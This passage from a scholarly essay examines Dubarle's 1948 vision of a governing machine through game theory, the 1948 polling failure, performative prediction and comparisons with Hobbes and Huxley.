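Anne and Paul would both do better in the second outcome than in the first. The state and Paul would both do better in the third than in the second, and the state and Anne would both do better in the first than in the third. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered such cycles a typical feature of social organisation and one of the main difficulties for any theory of it. They thought it unreasonable to expect a theory to predict which alliance would form. A theory could only describe how the partners would have to share the gains to keep each other from leaving.

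No choice of shares makes the state safe from every alliance. Each of the three pairs would need a combined share of at least 1 to have no reason to break away. The three pairs' shares would then add up to at least 3. That sum counts each player twice, so the three players together would need at least 1.5, but in this game their shares add up to 0.

Suppose the state changes the rules by passing a law that cancels any payment to Anne and Paul when they name each other. Now only an alliance with the state pays, and the two citizens have to compete for it. Each would accept any terms that leave them slightly better off than −1. If side payments are allowed, the state can therefore demand its partner's whole share and nearly 1 more, ending up with almost +2. The partner is then hardly better off than the citizen who was left out.

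Even then, Anne and Paul can both refuse to name the state, in which case no alliance forms and all three end with 0. A boycott or strike works this way. The state could try to break it by offering Anne half a unit to change sides, and she would gain by accepting unless something held her to her agreement with Paul. Forgó points out that the theory of coalitions assumes players can make binding agreements. To keep its +2, the state would have to stop citizens from making such agreements with each other while keeping its own agreements.

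### Whether the state would carry out its threats

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player loses the others gain, so a coalition always has a reason to press an outsider as hard as it can. Most of politics is not zero-sum, because punishing people also harms the punisher. Suppose the baker refuses to follow the plan. The state loses 1 if it leaves him alone and 4 if it cuts off his flour, since his neighbourhood then goes without bread. A machine that selects the most favourable decision will leave him alone. If the baker expects this, he can refuse safely, even though the state could ruin him.

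The threat becomes credible if the state commits itself beforehand, or if other bakers are watching and their obedience is worth more to the state than the extra loss of 3. A machine could help the state commit itself. Dubarle had said that his information machines could carry out their own solutions, and engineers could build one that automatically cut off the flour after any refusal. But such a machine would no longer choose the best decision in each situation, which was the purpose of the chess machine's method.

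Dubarle's conclusion therefore needs assumptions that he does not spell out. The state must be able to see what people are doing before it commits itself, at least wherever they could protect themselves by being unpredictable. It must have credible threats against people who would really be ruined on their own. It must also prevent its opponents from forming coalitions. Dubarle gets this last assumption by describing the state as the *sole* coordinator, but that is a political condition that computing power could not bring about. He wrote, however, only of what would follow if the state acquired these privileges. The added assumptions make his dilemma real for someone like the baker, but it does not hold for "any" player or "in any circumstances" without them.

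Dubarle's own description of politics as a game with incomplete rules further weakens his argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern required the definition of a game to be precise and exhaustive. If the rules are incomplete, neither a person nor the machine can calculate v({i}) or any other coalition value. Dubarle raised this difficulty himself a few lines later, when he added that the rules also change during play.

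### Many stable orders and no single best policy

Suppose that the rules were complete and the machine knew them all. It would still not find a single correct policy in the 1944 theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern say that one division of the gains upsets another if some coalition prefers it and has the power to enforce it. A solution, for them, is a set of divisions that meets two conditions:

1. No division in the set upsets another division in the set.
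2. Every division outside the set is upset by one inside it.

For the majority game, one solution consists of the three divisions in which two allies get +0.5 each and the third player gets −1. Moving from one of these to another benefits only one player, who cannot enforce the move alone. In any other division, at least two players have less than 0.5, so those two can ally and both do better. This solution treats the state and the citizens alike.

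But the same game has other solutions. In one of them, Paul always gets −1, and the state and Anne divide +1 between them in any way. This set also meets both conditions. Within it, Anne loses whatever the state gains, and vice versa, so they never both prefer a change. Any division that gives Paul more than −1 leaves the state and Anne with less than 1 between them, and they can both do better by excluding him. Owen (1970), in *The Four-Person Constant-Sum Games*, calls solutions that hold one player to a constant amount "discriminatory", and notes that every four-player game with a constant total has them.

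This is the closest the theory comes to Dubarle's picture, a stable order in which one person stays ruined while the others share the proceeds. But the order doesn't depend on superior calculation. Paul would offer Anne better terms than the state gives her, and the order lasts only because the state would outbid him and everyone accepts that Paul is the one to exclude. Anne and Paul could exclude the state instead, and that order would be equally stable.

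Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted each solution of a game as an "established order of society". They expected that the same physical basis could support several such orders, which might contradict one another. A governing machine would need some further instruction to choose between them. It would also need an account of how a society moves from one order to another. The theory offers little help with this because it is, in their words, "thoroughly static".

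Von Neumann and Morgenstern rejected the objection that human psychology puts economics beyond the reach of mathematics, so they would not have dismissed Dubarle's project on that ground. But they aimed to find out "where the equilibrium of forces lies", not what ought to happen, and they did not offer their theory as a guide to government. They also wrote that nobody yet had an answer to practical questions such as how to stabilise employment or distribute the national income, which a governing machine would face first.

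## Why did he expect human behaviour to defeat the forecasts?

Right after describing what the governing machine could do to a player who refused the plan, Dubarle wrote that "in spite of all this, perhaps fortunately," the machine "is not quite for a very near tomorrow." His reasons were that the amount of information to collect and process quickly still posed "very serious problems", and that the stability of the forecasts was "still beyond what we can seriously think of mastering".

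The word "still" suggests that he expected engineers to get past both obstacles one day. But a few lines later he wrote that changes in the rules of the game would "perhaps" make "the mechanical manipulation of human situations" radically fruitless. So he left open whether the machine was a long way off or would never work. His "perhaps fortunately" is much more reassuring if it would never work.

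### The amount of information

This obstacle was real in 1948. The ENIAC could hold twenty ten-digit numbers in its electronic memory and read about 125 punched cards a minute. Reading one card for each of France's inhabitants, about 41 million people, would have taken more than seven months of running day and night, and the prices on the first cards would have been useless long before the last card was read.

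This was a problem of speed and storage, and better hardware has largely solved it. At a hundred characters per person, the whole file would take up about four gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

Collecting more records doesn't overcome Wiener's objection that the runs of social statistics are too short, though. A government could record every loaf sold during a bread shortage and still have observed only one shortage.

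### Rules that change during play

Dubarle's other obstacle comes from the comparison with games. The rules, he wrote, are not only incomplete but "above all themselves a function of time". They change, potentially very rapidly, partly because play produces new material situations and partly because the players react psychologically "to the results obtained at each instant".

In the bread shortage, a price cap might drive some farmers to sell on a new black market. This would change the material situation and give everybody options that the machine had not counted. Households might also stop storing flour once they learn that the government releases grain whenever queues appear outside the bakeries. They would have the same options as before but choose differently among them.

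Chess is different because its rules stay fixed throughout the game. The position changes with every move, but a bishop moves the same way at move thirty as at move one, so a machine can usefully look ahead.

A change in the rules would not by itself defeat the forecasts. If the machine could predict exactly how people would respond to each result, it could treat those responses as part of a longer game with fixed rules. Dubarle's objection also depends on nobody knowing the responses well enough, or on small errors about them growing. He seems to have had the second problem in mind as well, since he used "stabilisation" in "the mathematical sense of the term". A process is stable in this sense if a small disturbance dies away, and unstable if it grows, as a ship's swings do when its rudder is overcorrected. He thought the forecasts could be stable only if the public was too unaware to react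 or was willing to leave matters to a few leaders.

### The failure of the Gallup poll

Dubarle's one example was the election of Harry Truman eight weeks earlier. He wrote that a fairly good illustration "seems to be given" by what had happened to "the Gallup system" in that election.

George Gallup ran the best-known American opinion poll. His final estimate gave Truman, the Democratic president, 44.5 per cent and the Republican Thomas Dewey 49.5. Truman won by 49.5 to 45.1, according to The American Presidency Project's *Real Clear Politics Average Accuracy Record*. Gallup's estimate of the gap was therefore off by 9.4 points. The other two national pollsters, Archibald Crossley and Elmo Roper, also predicted a Dewey victory.

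The Social Science Research Council, which represented American social scientists, appointed a committee of inquiry within days. On 27 December, the day before Dubarle's article appeared, the *New York Times* ran a report headlined "Poll Errors Laid to Poor Judgment". The inquiry's full report, Mosteller's *The pre-election polls of 1948* (1949), separates errors of sampling and interviewing from errors of forecasting. On forecasting, the committee blamed the pollsters for misjudging undecided voters and missing a late shift to Truman. It also thought they had promised more than their methods could deliver.

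The sampling was certainly poor. Pollsters gave each interviewer a quota, so many men and women of various ages and incomes, and let the interviewer choose the individuals. The historian Sarah Igo (2006), in *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy*, describes the consequences. Middle-class interviewers were reluctant to approach the poorest people, and working-class respondents gave them different answers from the ones they gave to working-class interviewers. The psychologist Daniel Katz had warned in 1942 that this made the polls underestimate the Democratic vote. Gallup's own record supports him:

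| Election | Democrat in Gallup's last poll | Democrat's result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 55.7 | 60.8 | 5.1 too low |
| 1940 | 52.0 | 54.7 | 2.7 too low |
| 1944 | 51.5 | 53.4 | 1.9 too low |
| 1948 | 44.5 | 49.5 | 5.0 too low |

Gallup had made a slightly larger error about the Democrat in 1936, but he had named the right winner, so few people minded.

The table also counts against the idea that voters were reacting to the forecasts. The Democrat led in Gallup's first three forecasts and trailed in the fourth. If voters had rallied to the candidate who was behind, he should have done worse than forecast the first three times and better the fourth. If they had rallied to the candidate who was ahead, the opposite should have happened. He did better than forecast all four times, as one would expect if the poll kept missing the same kind of voter.

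Late changes of mind probably explain much of the rest. Gallup's last figures dated from mid-October, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Gallup scorecard*, and the election was on 2 November. Interviews after the election suggested that about one voter in seven had decided in the final fortnight, and that about three-quarters of these chose Truman. If they had split evenly, his share would have been about 3.6 points lower. The average error in the three earlier elections was 3.2 points. Both figures are rough and may overlap, but their sum is more than Gallup's 5-point error.

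Turnout also contributed to the polls' failure in 1948. According to the condensed record in the *Proceedings of the American Association for Public Opinion Research* (1949), Roper told a conference in June 1949 that the pollsters had failed to find out who would vote. In the poorest wards of Boston, the Republican share had fallen from 32.2 per cent in 1944 to 17.5 per cent in 1948, while in the richest it had risen from 57.4 to 61.6 per cent, and more of the poor had voted. Igo writes that Black voters and women with low incomes and little schooling also turned out in larger numbers than the pollsters expected.

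The statistician Frederick Stephan told the same conference that investigators had found sources of error in every phase of polling but could not yet say how much each had contributed. The chairman, Bernard Berelson, doubted that anyone would ever know. There is also some reason to distrust the official weighting of the causes. Dominic Lusinchi (2018) argues that the Council's committee deliberately kept the dispute over sampling from becoming the centre of attention because social scientists were trying to win a place in the planned National Science Foundation.

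The election is therefore a weak example of people reacting to a forecast. Some Republicans may still have stayed at home because Dewey looked certain to win, but this would be hard to tell apart from an ordinary late shift. The forecasters may also have reacted to their own forecast. Deseret News' *Pollsters still learning from 1948 debacle* (1998) quotes Irving Crespi, later a researcher for Gallup, who had heard that Gallup planned a poll for the last two weeks and dropped it as a waste of money. If this second-hand story is true, Gallup was too confident in its forecast to run a poll that might have corrected it.

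Dubarle's broader claim that the rules change over time fits the 1948 election better. The pollsters had assumed that each group would vote at about its usual rate, but several did not.

The American election of 2016 raised the same questions. Forecasters put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at between 71 and more than 99 per cent, and Donald Trump won. In *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues (2017) again found that some voters had decided late and that samples were unbalanced. About 13 per cent of Wisconsin voters decided in the final week and favoured Trump by nearly 30 points, and many state polls had not corrected for including too many college graduates. Kennedy and colleagues described the effect of the confident forecasts on turnout as unknown.

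Experiments can isolate people's reaction to a forecast better than an election can. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes had people play a game in which voting cost money, and showed them different odds of winning. Participants voted less often when the odds looked lopsided. So a forecast can change behaviour, even if the 1948 election is poor evidence of it.

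### Can a public forecast come true?

A reflexive prediction is a forecast that changes the behaviour it forecasts. Twenty years before Dubarle's article, the economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928) that such effects made reliable public forecasts of the economy impossible. If a forecaster announces that prices will rise, traders act on the announcement and the price changes. The forecaster can adjust the forecast for this reaction, but traders can then anticipate the adjustment, and so on without end. Morgenstern also thought that economic data were too varied for ordinary probability theory, an objection close to Wiener's.

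He illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes. Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent, and Professor Moriarty is pursuing him. Holmes can stay on until Dover or get off at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects him at Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury, but Moriarty can foresee that, and Holmes can foresee that Moriarty will.

Morgenstern and von Neumann solved the puzzle in their later book. They gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes escaped through Dover, and 0 if Holmes got off at Canterbury while Moriarty went on. Moriarty should then go to Dover, and Holmes should get off at Canterbury, each with a probability of 60 per cent. As in matching pennies, neither gains anything by knowing the other's odds, so an observer could publish them in advance and still be right. The observer could also say that Moriarty has a 48 per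 cent chance of catching Holmes, but not where Holmes will get off. The theory that Dubarle used to make the machine plausible could therefore already provide only probabilities, not an exact prediction, in a case like this one.

In 1954 two papers gave a more general answer. Both examined when a self-consistent forecast exists, meaning a published forecast that comes true after people have reacted to it. Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* dealt with polls, while Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* used the price of a farm product as its main example.

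If a pollster forecasts that a candidate will get p percent of the vote, the candidate then receives f(p) percent. Simon assumed that f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The result cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100, so the forecast and result must be equal at some p from 0 to 100, and that p is a self-consistent forecast. For forecasts of several quantities, the same conclusion follows from a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer.

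Every possible forecast can be wrong if voters' response to forecasts is not continuous. Suppose voters look only at who is ahead, and the candidate gets 48 per cent after any forecast of 50 or more and 52 per cent after any lower one. Such a response is plausible because many people remember only the name of the predicted winner.

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert later objected that a real electorate is finite, so vote shares move in tiny steps and Brouwer's theorem doesn't strictly apply. With millions of voters, though, the steps are far smaller than any pollster's error. A more practical difficulty is that the pollster has to know how voters will react to a published forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that, under their conditions, anyone who knew this and could make a correct private forecast could also make a correct public one, but they did not show how to find out how people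 would react.

### A forecast that overshoots

A simple version of Simon's problem shows how a self-consistent forecast can exist and still be hard to reach. Suppose that

f(p) = 52 − b(p − 50).

The candidate gets 52 per cent if the pollster publishes a tie. For every point above 50 in the forecast, she loses b points, because some of her supporters relax and stay at home. The self-consistent forecast is

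p* = 50 + 2/(1 + b).

If b is 0.5, this is about 51.3. If b is 1.5, it is 50.8.

Now suppose the pollster doesn't know b. He publishes 52, asks people again how they will vote, publishes the new figure, and continues in this way through the campaign:

| Forecast | b = 0.5 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 52 | 52 |
| Second | 51 | 49 |
| Third | 51.5 | 53.5 |
| Fourth | 51.25 | 46.75 |
| Fifth | 51.375 | 56.875 |

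In the middle column the forecasts settle near 51.3. In the last column they swing ever more widely, although a correct forecast of 50.8 exists the whole time. The reason is that each round multiplies the distance from p* by −b. The error changes sign every time, shrinks if b is less than 1, and grows if b is more than 1. (The formula can't hold for ever, since it would eventually predict shares above 100 or below 0.)

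The pollster can reduce the swings by correcting less. If he moves only halfway from his last forecast to the new figure, then with b = 1.5 he publishes 52, 50.5, 50.875 and about 50.78, and his forecasts soon settle at 50.8. Halfway corrections make the forecasts settle for any b below 3. Wiener's steering engine can also swing when it corrects too strongly, and weaker corrections steady it too. So the instability that Dubarle feared depends partly on how strongly the forecaster corrects.

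The formula also shows why we cannot tell from the 1948 election alone how voters reacted to the forecast. Gallup predicted that Truman would get 47.3 per cent of the votes for the two main candidates, and he got 52.3. Voters may have ignored the forecast, in which case he would have got 52.3 per cent anyway. Or b may have been 1, in which case he would have got 49.7 per cent and lost without an underdog's sympathy vote. Both explanations fit the result exactly, so choosing between them would require several elections or an experiment.

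A correct forecast may still have changed the result. With b = 1.5, publishing a forecast of 50.8 lowers the candidate's result by 1.2 points compared with publishing a tie, even though the forecast turns out to be accurate.

A forecaster can have much more power if people like to back the winner. Suppose every point by which the forecast puts a candidate above or below 50% moves the candidate's vote two points from 50% in the same direction, but committed voters keep the result between 45% and 55%. Then forecasts of 45%, 50% and 55% would all come true. A pollster who knew this could decide the winner by publishing either 45% or 55%, and the forecast would be right in both cases. The reactions that Dubarle worried would defeat the forecast would here give the forecaster control of the election.

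### When the government acts on the forecast

Keeping a governing machine's forecasts secret could prevent reactions of this kind, but people would still react to its decisions, which could not be kept secret. Dubarle wrote about reactions to results, not to published forecasts, so reactions to decisions are probably closer to what he meant.

The American economist Robert Lucas set out the problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists at the time used past data to estimate how people saved, invested and set prices, and used those estimates to compare policies. Lucas objected that people's past behaviour depended partly on what they expected the government to do. If the government adopts a new rule, their expectations change, and the old estimates may no longer hold. For instance, a firm that expects a tax credit for new machinery next year may put off buying until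 then, although no such delay appears in the earlier data.

In the bread shortage example, suppose that farmers held back 30 per cent of their grain in past shortages, when the government never intervened, in the hope of a better price. The machine uses this figure and recommends releasing grain from the reserve whenever the price passes a certain level. Once farmers understand the rule, they may sell earlier because waiting no longer pays, which would make shortages milder. The mills may also keep smaller stocks because they count on the reserve, which would make shortages more likely. The machine cannot determine from past data which effect will be stronger.

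Lucas thought policy could still work. He wanted economists to model people's aims and constraints, which might stay the same when the rules changed, and to compare lasting rules rather than single decisions. Economists dispute how much his objection matters in practice. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Neil Ericsson and John Irons found very little evidence that policy changes had broken estimated relationships in the way he described. Some people do not notice a new rule, or find it too much trouble to respond.

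Computer scientists have returned to the problem since 2020 as "performative prediction", which Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced in a paper of that title. For example, when a bank scores loan applicants, they learn what raises the score and change their behaviour. The bank then retrains its model on the new data, and the applicants adjust again.

Perdomo and his co-authors gave a condition under which this retraining settles down. Let ε measure how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. Let γ measure how sharply the model's average error rises as one moves away from the best model, and β how strongly a change in the data or the model alters the direction of the next correction. If the error function is smooth and has a single lowest point of this kind, repeated retraining converges whenever

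ε < γ/β.

The condition requires that people not react too strongly to changes in the model. For the vote example with squared error, ε is b and γ/β is 1, so the condition is b < 1, the same boundary as before. In simulated credit scoring, retraining settled when applicants reacted mildly and failed to settle when they reacted strongly.

The model that retraining reaches is correct for the behaviour it produces, but another model might have produced better or more predictable behaviour. A forecaster with enough influence can therefore reduce its errors by changing people's behaviour instead of understanding it better. Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner called this capacity *Performative Power* (2022) and proposed measuring it by how much a firm can change what its users do by changing its algorithm. In 2024 Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Hardt measured it for online search,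 using a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results and recorded users' clicks.

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2022), by Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj, relaxes the original assumptions by letting the population respond gradually, so that its behaviour depends on earlier models as well as the current one. This describes a society better, because people take time to notice a new rule and still remember the previous one. Retraining can still settle, but again only if the reactions are weak enough.

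### Forecasting people and steering them

Machines now forecast human affairs about as well as the best people do. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. Language models can also imitate survey respondents. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. On a standard social survey, the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Such simulations are much closer to a machine that knows "average psychology" than anything available in 1948. But *Synthetic Replacements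 for Human Survey Data?* (2024), by James Bisbee and colleagues, found that an earlier model's simulated respondents varied too little, and that their answers shifted with the wording of the instructions and the month of the test.

These tests mostly cover forecasts that don't affect what they predict. A bot that estimates the chance of an election result or a central bank's decision usually has no influence on it, and survey respondents do not see the simulation's predictions of their answers. But a government that acts on its forecasts needs to know what people will do if it takes one measure instead of another, including measures it has never tried.

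A school warning system in Wisconsin shows how much these two kinds of knowledge can differ. The state used it for years to predict which pupils were likely to drop out, so that schools could help them. Perdomo, Tolani Britton, Hardt and Rediet Abebe, in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), found that it ranked pupils accurately by risk. It may have raised the graduation rate by a few per cent, but they could not rule out that it had no effect.

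A state could learn more by trying a policy in randomly chosen districts, measuring the result and correcting in small steps, as the pollster does when he moves only halfway. This would work best for reactions that stay roughly the same from one trial to the next, such as how much less bread households buy when the price rises. The results would be least reliable when people understand the trial and stand to gain from its outcome. A farmer who knows that officials will use this year's sales to set next year's price may sell less grain than he otherwise would.

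## What is the new Leviathan, and what would bring it about?

A farmer is hard to predict if he understands what officials will do with his sales figures, but not if he has never heard of the scheme. Dubarle saw that a government could therefore improve its forecasts by preventing people from reacting, as well as by learning how they react. His hope that human behaviour would make the machine fail holds only as long as nobody makes people predictable.

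### The two conditions

Dubarle wrote that, "as far as one can judge", only two conditions could stabilise the game. One is "a sufficient unawareness" in the mass of the players, which the informed players exploit and can also organise, with what he called an apparatus for paralysing the consciousness of the masses. The other is enough willingness to rely on "one or a few leaders of the game", who enjoy an arbitrary privilege for the sake of stability. He called this a "harsh lesson of cold mathematics" but gave no derivation.

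The earlier example of the vote supplies part of one. The candidate lost b points for every point the forecast put her above 50, and if the pollster published each new figure in full, his forecasts settled only if b was below 1. Suppose b would be 1.5 if every voter followed the forecasts, but only a share s do, and the rest vote as they would have anyway. Then b is 1.5 × s, and the forecasts settle if s is less than two-thirds. Keeping slightly more than a third of the voters ignorant of the forecasts would be "sufficient".

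In this calculation, voters who know the forecast but leave the response to their leaders steady the result as much as ignorant voters do, because neither group reacts to the forecast. A forecaster looking only at the figures could not tell whether the public was deceived or content to defer.

Dubarle probably took the first condition from Wiener, who wrote that fools behave as predictably as "the struggles of a rat in a maze". Wiener also explained how something like the paralysing apparatus could arise without anyone planning it. In a large society, people depend on newspapers, radio, films, schools and churches to know what is going on. The less profitable of these disappear, and a small class of wealthy men controls the rest, which also attract people who want power.

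But Wiener thought this control made a society less stable. The difference is that Wiener's knaves compete with one another. If the public stops reacting while three party leaders still bid for each other's support, the leaders' alliances can cycle like those of the state, Anne and Paul. Dubarle's first condition is therefore enough only if the informed players also agree among themselves, or if one of them controls the others.

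The second condition raises the question of who would lead. Wiener compared people who hope to tame power to mice who want to put a bell on the cat, and asked who would keep power from returning to "those most avid for it". By calling the privilege arbitrary, Dubarle granted that stability doesn't depend on choosing good leaders.

### A stable game among informed players

Dubarle's claim that only these two conditions can stabilise a game is doubtful. The pollster could steady his forecasts by correcting them only halfway, even with every voter watching. Wiener's small communities can also be stable without widespread ignorance or a privileged leader, because public opinion puts pressure on anyone who takes advantage of his neighbours until he stops or leaves.

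In 1974, the game theorist Robert Aumann described a more general exception, now called a correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a plan at random, using odds that everyone knows, and privately tells each player which part to play. The plan is an equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, illustrates this with a game of the kind called Chicken. Suppose that Anne and Paul are in a dispute, and each can yield or insist. The first number in each pair is Anne's payoff and the second is Paul's:

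| | Paul yields | Paul insists |
|---|---|---|
| Anne yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Anne insists | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a mediator, the game has three equilibria in the ordinary sense, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. In two of them, one player always insists and the other always yields. These match Dubarle's second condition well, since the privilege is arbitrary and the arrangement is stable. In the third, each player yields with a probability of two-thirds. Each then averages about 4.67, and one time in nine both insist and get nothing.

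Now a mediator chooses among three outcomes, each with a probability of one-third: both yield, only Anne insists, or only Paul insists. The mediator tells Anne her own part and not Paul's. If her advice is to insist, she knows that Paul's is to yield, so she gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. If her advice is to yield, Paul is equally likely to have either instruction, and her expected payoffs are:

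obeying: (6 + 2)/2 = 4

disobeying: (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5

She does better by obeying in both cases, and so does Paul, because his position is the same. Each averages (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, more than in the third equilibrium, and they never both insist.

Anne obeys the mediator because she gains by it, without any goodwill towards the mediator, who has no stake in the game and could be a machine that draws lots. Her obedience therefore differs from the deference Dubarle described, though a defender of his could argue that the two are the same. Later theorists showed that under suitable assumptions players can reach the same results by exchanging messages, without any mediator, according to *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024), a review of work that followed from Aumann's idea.

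The arrangement does require that Anne and Paul not know each other's instructions. If Anne could see that both had been told to yield, she would insist and take 7. But she knows the rules, the payoffs and the odds, and Paul is no better informed, so nobody exploits her ignorance. They can also avoid secrecy by tossing a coin in public to decide who insists, in which case each averages 4.5. After the toss, neither has a reason to break the agreement, because the loser would get 0 instead of 2 by insisting, and the winner would get 6 instead of 7 by yielding.

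Dubarle's "stabilisation" also requires the arrangement to survive a disturbance, which is a stricter test. Suppose each player does the opposite of the advice a quarter of the time. A player told to yield still expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from disobeying, and a player told to insist expects 5.25 from obeying and 5 from disobeying. Obeying remains better until each player disobeys a third of the time.

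Experiments suggest that real people might stay within that limit. Forges and Ray report that in a Chicken game run by John Duffy and Nick Feltovich, players followed about 75 per cent of a mediator's advice when following it was in their interest, but only 53 per cent when it was not, barely more than if they had chosen at random. In another experiment, people were less willing to follow advice when the payoffs were more unequal. This also counts against Dubarle's second condition, since people may be less willing to accept a leader's privilege the more he gains from it.

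There is also some evidence that players can reach correlated equilibria by themselves. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied a simple rule by which players adjust their choices according to how much they regret not choosing differently. If everyone follows it, the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria. But the frequencies may not settle on a single equilibrium, so a forecaster might still not know which to expect.

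Real politics is much less orderly than this game, because Dubarle's players do not know all the rules, and the rules keep changing. Citizens would also have to trust the mediator, who could favour Paul by always telling him to insist and Anne to yield, a plan that is just as stable. The basic definition of a correlated equilibrium only requires that no *single* player can gain by disobeying, so a group could still gain by disobeying together. Theorists have since defined versions that also guard against coalitions, but these are harder to satisfy.

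Aumann also assumed that people's estimates of probability differ only because their information differs. Without this assumption, almost anything can be stable. He gives a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, but each expects to win 3 because they hold different beliefs about what will happen. Similarly, rival parties often both expect to win an election.

Dubarle's "alone" is therefore wrong about games in general. He might still be right about a large state whose people distrust every possible mediator, but that would be a political claim, which the mathematics does not prove.

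### Two Leviathans

Dubarle used his two conditions to explain "the adventure of our century", which he thought was wavering between endless turbulence and the rise of "a prodigious political Leviathan". He added that Hobbes's Leviathan had been only a pleasant joke by comparison.

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), had already described the state as a kind of machine. He starts from automata, engines that move by springs and wheels as a watch does, and calls the state an artificial man, larger and stronger than a natural one. Sovereignty is its soul, reward and punishment are its nerves, counsellors are its memory, and civil war is its death. This is close to Dubarle's comparison of relays with synapses, except that Hobbes's artificial man is made entirely of people.

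Hobbes and Dubarle also differ about how a ruler comes to know the people he rules. Hobbes thought that a person who governs a nation must look into himself to find the hopes and fears that all people share, whereas Dubarle's machine would learn "average psychology" from data.

In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes's state begins with a covenant in which each person promises every other to let one man or one assembly govern him, provided that the other promises the same. Dubarle's second condition resembles this, since both have people knowingly give up their own judgment to end the turbulence. But the covenant is more binding. Hobbes held that a person who rejects the majority's choice of sovereign returns to a state of war, where anyone may destroy him without injustice. Dubarle's state offers a similar choice, between cooperation and ruin, but claims to need no violence.

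The first condition has no counterpart in the covenant, because people cannot authorise an arrangement they know nothing about. Hobbes did let the sovereign decide which doctrines threaten the peace and who examines books before publication, because people act on their opinions. His subjects could therefore end up knowing as little as Dubarle's masses. But in Hobbes's theory they agreed to give the sovereign this power, whereas Dubarle's informed players have power because the public is ignorant.

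The two men also disagree about injustice. Hobbes writes that a sovereign may commit "iniquity, but not injustice", because the subjects have authorized everything he does. Dubarle feared a state founded on an injustice that was "deliberate and conscious of itself". That charge fits the first condition much better than the second. If people really agree to give a few leaders an arbitrary privilege, Hobbes could reply that nobody has wronged them, and Dubarle does not say why that reply would be wrong.

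Hobbes admitted that subjects might be miserable under an unlimited power, but thought the worst they could suffer was "scarce sensible" next to the miseries of civil war. He would have chosen the Leviathan over the turbulence that Dubarle presents as the alternative, but Dubarle himself recommends neither.

### The statistical happiness of the masses

Dubarle feared "an enormous world city" in which this founding injustice would be the only possible condition for "a statistical happiness of the masses". Such a world would be "worse than hell for any lucid soul". In the transcription by Pièces et main d'œuvre, the newspaper's subheadings have a bracketed question mark after the word "happiness".

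Dubarle does not define statistical happiness, but he presumably meant happiness as measured by government statistics. Suppose a government asks a hundred people to rate their lives out of ten. Under one plan, everybody answers 6. Under another, 95 people answer 8 and the five it ruins answer 0, for an average of 7.6. A machine that maximised the average would choose the second plan. If the 95 knew about the five, some of them might give lower ratings, so keeping them unaware would improve the average as well as the forecasts.

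The lucid soul is the person who would see that the general contentment depended on an injustice, but she could do little about it. In the voting example, the forecasts settle as long as fewer than two-thirds of the voters follow them, so a few people who understood the system would not upset it.

Triclot reads this passage as a radical dystopia, a world run entirely by calculation in which politics has become a technique. This is a fair description of the finished city, but calculation alone would not produce it. Both of Dubarle's conditions depend on how people act, since either some people keep the rest in ignorance or the rest hand over their judgment.

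Aldous Huxley had already imagined a city of this kind in *Brave New World* (1932). Dubarle never names him, but the novel's French title appears in quotation marks both in the headline and in the remark about lovers of the *meilleur des mondes*. French readers also knew the phrase from *Candide*, where Voltaire uses it to mock optimism. The motto of Huxley's World State ends with "Stability". The state breeds people for their work, teaches them in their sleep to enjoy it, and gives them a drug for any unhappiness that remains. Most of them don't know they could live differently. The ten Controllers do, and one of them, Mustapha Mond, calmly explains why he gave up truth for happiness. John, a young man from outside, comes to understand the system and hangs himself.

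Huxley's story therefore has an unaware public, a few informed rulers and a lucid soul. But his rulers have to remake people before birth. Dubarle's state would take people as they are. It would need only forecasts, the power to make offers that people would lose too much by refusing, and enough people who did not notice.

### Paris and world government

Dubarle wrote of a *world* city at a time when world government was a public cause in Paris. The United Nations General Assembly met there, at the Palais de Chaillot, from September to December 1948. Garry Davis, a former US bomber pilot who had given up his American citizenship that May, camped on the steps of the Palais and declared himself a citizen of the world. In November he and his supporters interrupted a session to call for world government. Albert Camus and other well-known writers supported him, and in December thousands came to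 hear him at the Vélodrome d'Hiver.

Dubarle's article mentions neither Davis nor the United Nations, so the link is circumstantial. But many of his readers had followed these events and would have recognised the idea of a "single government of the planet", which its supporters hoped would end war. Dubarle's talk of turbulence and inadequate politicians would not have seemed exaggerated, since the Berlin blockade was six months old and three French governments had fallen between July and September.

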